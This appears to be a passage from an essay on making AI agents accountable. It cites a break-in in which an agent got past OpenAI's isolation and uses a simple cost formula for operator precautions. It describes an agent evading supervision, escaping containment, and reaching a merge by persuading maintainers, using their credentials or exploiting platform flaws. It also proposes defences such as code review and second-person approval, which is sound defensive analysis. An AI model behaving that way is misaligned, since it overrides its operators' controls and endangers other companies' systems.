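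Here the operator was a well-known company that controlled the models, the instructions and the machines, and it had a great deal to lose. On 16 November the State of California filed a lawsuit that, according to Blycha and colleagues, accuses OpenAI of endangering the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. No court has yet ruled on that accusation, but the risk of such a lawsuit did not prevent the break-in.

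The threat of a penalty can still make an operator take more care. Let *c* be the cost of a precaution, *p*₀ and *p*₁ the chance of a breach without and with it, and *L* what a breach would cost the operator. The precaution pays for itself when

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *c*

Suppose ten hours of supervision would cut the chance of a breach from 20% to 5%. A self-interested operator will provide it if they would lose more than about 67 hours to a breach. If the agent often gets around the supervision, so that the chance falls only to 18%, the loss has to exceed 500 hours. An operator facing a penalty that large might switch the agent off instead. That would be a good result if the agent breaks into other companies' systems, but a project that wants help with its documentation might lose a useful contributor.

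The break-in also shows a limit of containment. A restriction can work on an agent that doesn't fear punishment, but only if it withstands whatever the agent tries, which OpenAI's isolation did not. A code project can use simpler restrictions. An agent without permission to merge has to persuade someone who has it, use that person's credentials or find a flaw in the platform. Maintainers can guard against persuasion by reading code before they merge it, but stolen credentials and platform flaws need separate security measures, such as requiring a second person to approve each release.
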